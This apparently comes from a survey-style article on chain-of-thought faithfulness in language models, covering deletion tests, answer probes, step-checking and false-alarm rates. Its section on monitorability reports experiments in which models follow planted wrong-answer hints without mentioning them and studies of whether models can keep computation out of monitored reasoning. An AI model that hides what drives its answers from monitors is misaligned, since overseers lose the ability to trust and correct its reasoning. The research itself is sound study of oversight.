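On the story problems, Gemma almost always reached the right answer despite the false step, and it explicitly corrected the mistake in only 1.6% of cases. Perhaps the written steps had little effect on its answers, or the model may have recalculated the right number from the problem. Jia and Mu note that their test measures whether the steps constrain the answer, not whether they reflect the model's internal computation. Both models are also small and dated.

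In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), Basu and Chakraborty instead deleted one sentence at a time from a solution and asked for the answer again. On GSM8K, the share of deletions that changed the answer varied greatly.

| Model | Deletions that changed the answer |
|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 1.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.7% |
| o4-mini | 87.5% |
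| DeepSeek-R1, 70-billion-parameter version | 92.5% |

Reasoning can be useful even when the share is low. Kimi-K2.5 solved 96% of the problems when it wrote out its steps and only 2% when it had to answer immediately, so it needed to write something. Solutions often repeat intermediate results. If a model writes "Bob has 5 apples" and then "Carol has 1 more than Bob, so she has 5 + 1 = 6", the second sentence still contains the 5 after we delete the first.

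Basu and Chakraborty attribute the high shares to reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. This explanation is uncertain because they inferred which models had received such training partly from the models' behavior.

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, left the text as it was. They stopped a solution after each step, had the model finish it 50 times, and counted how often it reached its original answer. If V is the probability of that answer before a step and Q the probability after it, the step's importance, which they call its advantage, is

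A = Q − V

In one solution to a geometry problem, a sentence in which the model questioned its own work raised the probability from about 52% to 94%, while an earlier sentence with similar wording did not change it. When the small model Qwen3-1.7B ran without extended thinking, only 1.8% of its steps clearly changed the probability by more than 10 percentage points. Almost all solutions to problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, had at least one such step, but a smaller share of solutions to GSM8K problems did.

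A step can be essential to a proof and still have an advantage of zero. If the model would write "3 + 2 = 5" in all 50 continuations, the probability of the right answer is 100% before and after that step, yet the proof needs it. Du and colleagues make the same point about evaluating logical expressions. Their measure identifies steps where the outcome was still open, which can differ from the steps that a proof shows the conclusion depends on.

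### Reading the answer inside the network

Researchers can sometimes detect a model's answer before the model writes it. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict a model's final answer from its internal activity. They also had another language model read the reasoning written so far and report which answer, if any, it indicated.

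On MMLU, which has exam questions that mainly require recall, the probe could often predict DeepSeek-R1's answer near the beginning, long before the text revealed it. On GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, predictions from the probe and from the text improved gradually and at nearly the same rate. The average difference between the two rates was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS-120B, the differences were 0.435 and 0.227, so its text lagged behind the probe even on the harder questions.

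Boppana and colleagues stopped a model's reasoning as soon as a probe predicted the answer with high confidence. This saved up to 80% of the tokens on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond with similar accuracy, so much of the later text was unnecessary for the answer. Early detection alone would not have shown this, because a probe can detect an answer before the model's answer is fixed.

### Problems that require writing

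Emmons and colleagues replied to these doubts in 2025 in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*. A model can keep a calculation out of its written reasoning only if it can do the calculation without writing, so on a hard enough problem the necessary work has to appear in the text.

Emmons and colleagues tested only Gemini models. Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, repeated the experiment with eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Each model answered 60 science questions that it could normally get right. A simple hint placed a wrong answer in a tag next to the question, while a complex hint gave a rule that the model had to use to compute the wrong answer.

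The researchers measured how often a model followed a hint without mentioning it, then subtracted how often it chose the same wrong answer without a hint. For GPT-5.5, the difference was 38 percentage points with simple hints and 5 with complex ones. Most models were close to zero with complex hints. Qwen3.5-122B was the highest at 17 points, but it received a different kind of complex hint.

The results fit the claim that hard calculations have to appear in the text, but they have other possible explanations. A model may have ignored a complex hint because it could not work the hint out, or because it was less inclined to use the hint after reasoning about it in the text. Dhoot and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment cannot distinguish between these two possibilities.

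What counts as hard also depends on the model. When the hint required multiplying large numbers, writing out the steps raised GPT-5.5's accuracy at working out the hint by 44 to 56 points, but Claude Opus 4.8's by at most 12. A strong model may therefore be able to solve a ten-step story problem without writing out the steps. Asking for the answer immediately tests this. If accuracy falls sharply, the model needs to write, though it may not need every step it writes.

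A valid proof for the Alice and Bob problem is weak evidence of how a model found the answer, since almost any current model could give the answer without writing anything first. A valid proof is much better evidence if the problem is long and the model gets it wrong when it has to answer without writing anything first.

### Right answers with wrong steps

A 2023 test of GPT-3 gave an early sign that a model can answer correctly despite misunderstanding a problem. Opedal and colleagues picked a random container or relation from each MathWorld graph and used a template to turn it into a question. For the story about Will, the question might be how much money he has left after buying the game. They gave GPT-3 the templated question and the story's original question in separate prompts.

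| | Intermediate question right | Intermediate question wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original question right | 46.0% | 25.7% |
| Original question wrong | 11.0% | 17.3% |

GPT-3 gave the right final answer but got the intermediate question wrong in 25.7% of cases. It answered 64% of the intermediate questions correctly when its final answer was right and 39% when its final answer was wrong, so the two abilities were related, but far from perfectly. Opedal and colleagues suspected that GPT-3 relied on shortcuts, though they caution that the templated wording could explain some of the failures. GPT-3 is now several generations old, so this result is only of historical interest.

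In the 2026 experiment by Chen, Zhou and Zhang, a judge model rejected the reasoning behind about 76% of right answers when the trained model was rewarded for the answer alone. When it was rewarded for checked steps, the rate fell to about 18%. The trained model was small and the logic problems were of a narrow kind, so these rates can't be used to judge the leading models of late 2026.

Rates like these also depend on the judge. In *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2026), four models looked for errors in step-by-step solutions and classified 68% to 83% of steps correctly. Giving them the right final answer made no significant difference in 11 of 12 comparisons, so even a judge that knows the answer may have trouble finding the faulty step.

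Some right answers are guesses. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (2026) describes a solution by the tiny model Qwen3-0.6B in which the final answer, 80, does not follow from anything before it. The model wrote that its reasoning did not support the guess. Most such guesses are wrong, but a test that compares only final answers will mark the lucky ones correct.

### From tested problems to new ones

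A model that passes every check may still fail on other problems of the same kind. If it passes 60 out of 60, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 5%, because a model with that failure rate would pass all 60 about once in 22 attempts. If it passes 400 out of 400, the corresponding limit is about 0.75%.

These limits apply only to problems like the ones in the test. A small change can matter a great deal, as o1-preview's failures on shuffled MathGAP stories showed. A thousand more tests in the original order would not have revealed that weakness. A good sample therefore has to vary the stories' length, wording, order and irrelevant facts.

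Evidence that a model relies on its written steps has the same limitation. Results on hints and multiplication differ so much between models and tasks that Dhoot and colleagues recommend establishing this reliance separately for each model.

### Reasons for a failed check

Suppose Alice has 3 apples, Bob has 2 more than Alice, and Carol has twice as many as Bob. A model's solution can fail a check for several reasons, most of which are not mistakes in the model's reasoning.

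| Cause | Example | How to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped step | The model writes "Carol has 10 apples" without first giving Bob's number. | Ask for the missing line, or test the claim with a solver. |
| Unstated premise | "Alice buys a dozen eggs, so she has 12" assumes that she had none before. | Add the premise and repeat the check. |
| Bad translation | The formula gives Bob twice as many apples as Carol. | Compare the formula with the sentence. |
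| Solver timeout | The solver returns "unknown". | Allow more time, or try another solver. |
| Abandoned attempt | "Maybe Bob has 6. No, 3 + 2 is 5." | Read the lines that follow. |
| Reasoning error | "Carol has 5 + 2 = 7 apples." | Rule out the other causes. |

A solver can often help identify why a check failed. If the premises leave a claim undetermined, the solver can produce a situation in which the premises are true and the claim is false. For the claim about eggs, Alice might have had 4 eggs and now have 16. A reader can then decide whether the story was meant to exclude that situation. A timeout provides no such example, so it should have its own label.

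A failed check is a poor predictor of a wrong answer. In the VeriCoT experiments, most reasoning chains that failed the check still had the right answer.

In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) measured how often such failures are false alarms. Their system, ReasonDiag, uses a language model and Z3 to test whether each sentence follows from its premises, and searches the web to check factual claims. They tried it on 13 chains of thought containing 1,171 checkable sentences that people had examined for errors.

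On average, ReasonDiag found 80.1% of the faulty sentences, but only 30.6% of the sentences it flagged were faulty. When the researchers asked GPT-5 directly whether each sentence was wrong, it found 65.8% of the errors, and 43.2% of its flags were right. ReasonDiag produces many false alarms partly because any small leap or unstated assumption makes its logic test fail. It also flags a factual claim if it finds conflicting sources or none. The researchers accepted this because they designed the system for people who would review the flags and could dismiss a false alarm more easily than they could find a missed error. A system that automatically rejected every flagged solution would need far fewer false alarms.

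### False alarms over ten steps

A false-alarm rate that seems low for one step can be high for a whole solution. Suppose a checker wrongly rejects 5% of valid steps, and these mistakes are independent. A flawless ten-step solution passes only if all ten steps pass, and the probability of that is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

The checker therefore rejects about 40% of flawless solutions.

| False alarms per valid step | Flawless ten-step solutions rejected |
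|---|---|
| 1% | 10% |
| 5% | 40% |
| 10% | 65% |
| 20% | 89% |

To interpret a rejection, we also need to know how often the model makes mistakes. Suppose 1% of its steps are wrong and the checker catches 80% of those. Out of 1,000 ten-step solutions, about 904 will have no errors and 96 will have at least one.

| | Passed | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Flawless | 541 | 363 |
| At least one error | 12 | 84 |
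| Total | 553 | 447 |

Only 84 of the 447 rejected solutions (19%) contain an error. A pass is much more informative, since 98% of the solutions that pass are error-free. The pass rate of 55% greatly understates the share of error-free solutions, which is 90%.

Checking every flagged step a second time greatly reduces the number of flawless solutions rejected. Suppose the second check is as accurate as the first and independent of it, and a step counts as wrong only if it fails both. The number of flawless solutions rejected then falls from 363 to 22, and 74% of the rejected solutions contain an error, but the number of faulty solutions that pass rises from 12 to 33.

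The second check has to be truly independent to achieve this, so it should not reuse the first one's translation.
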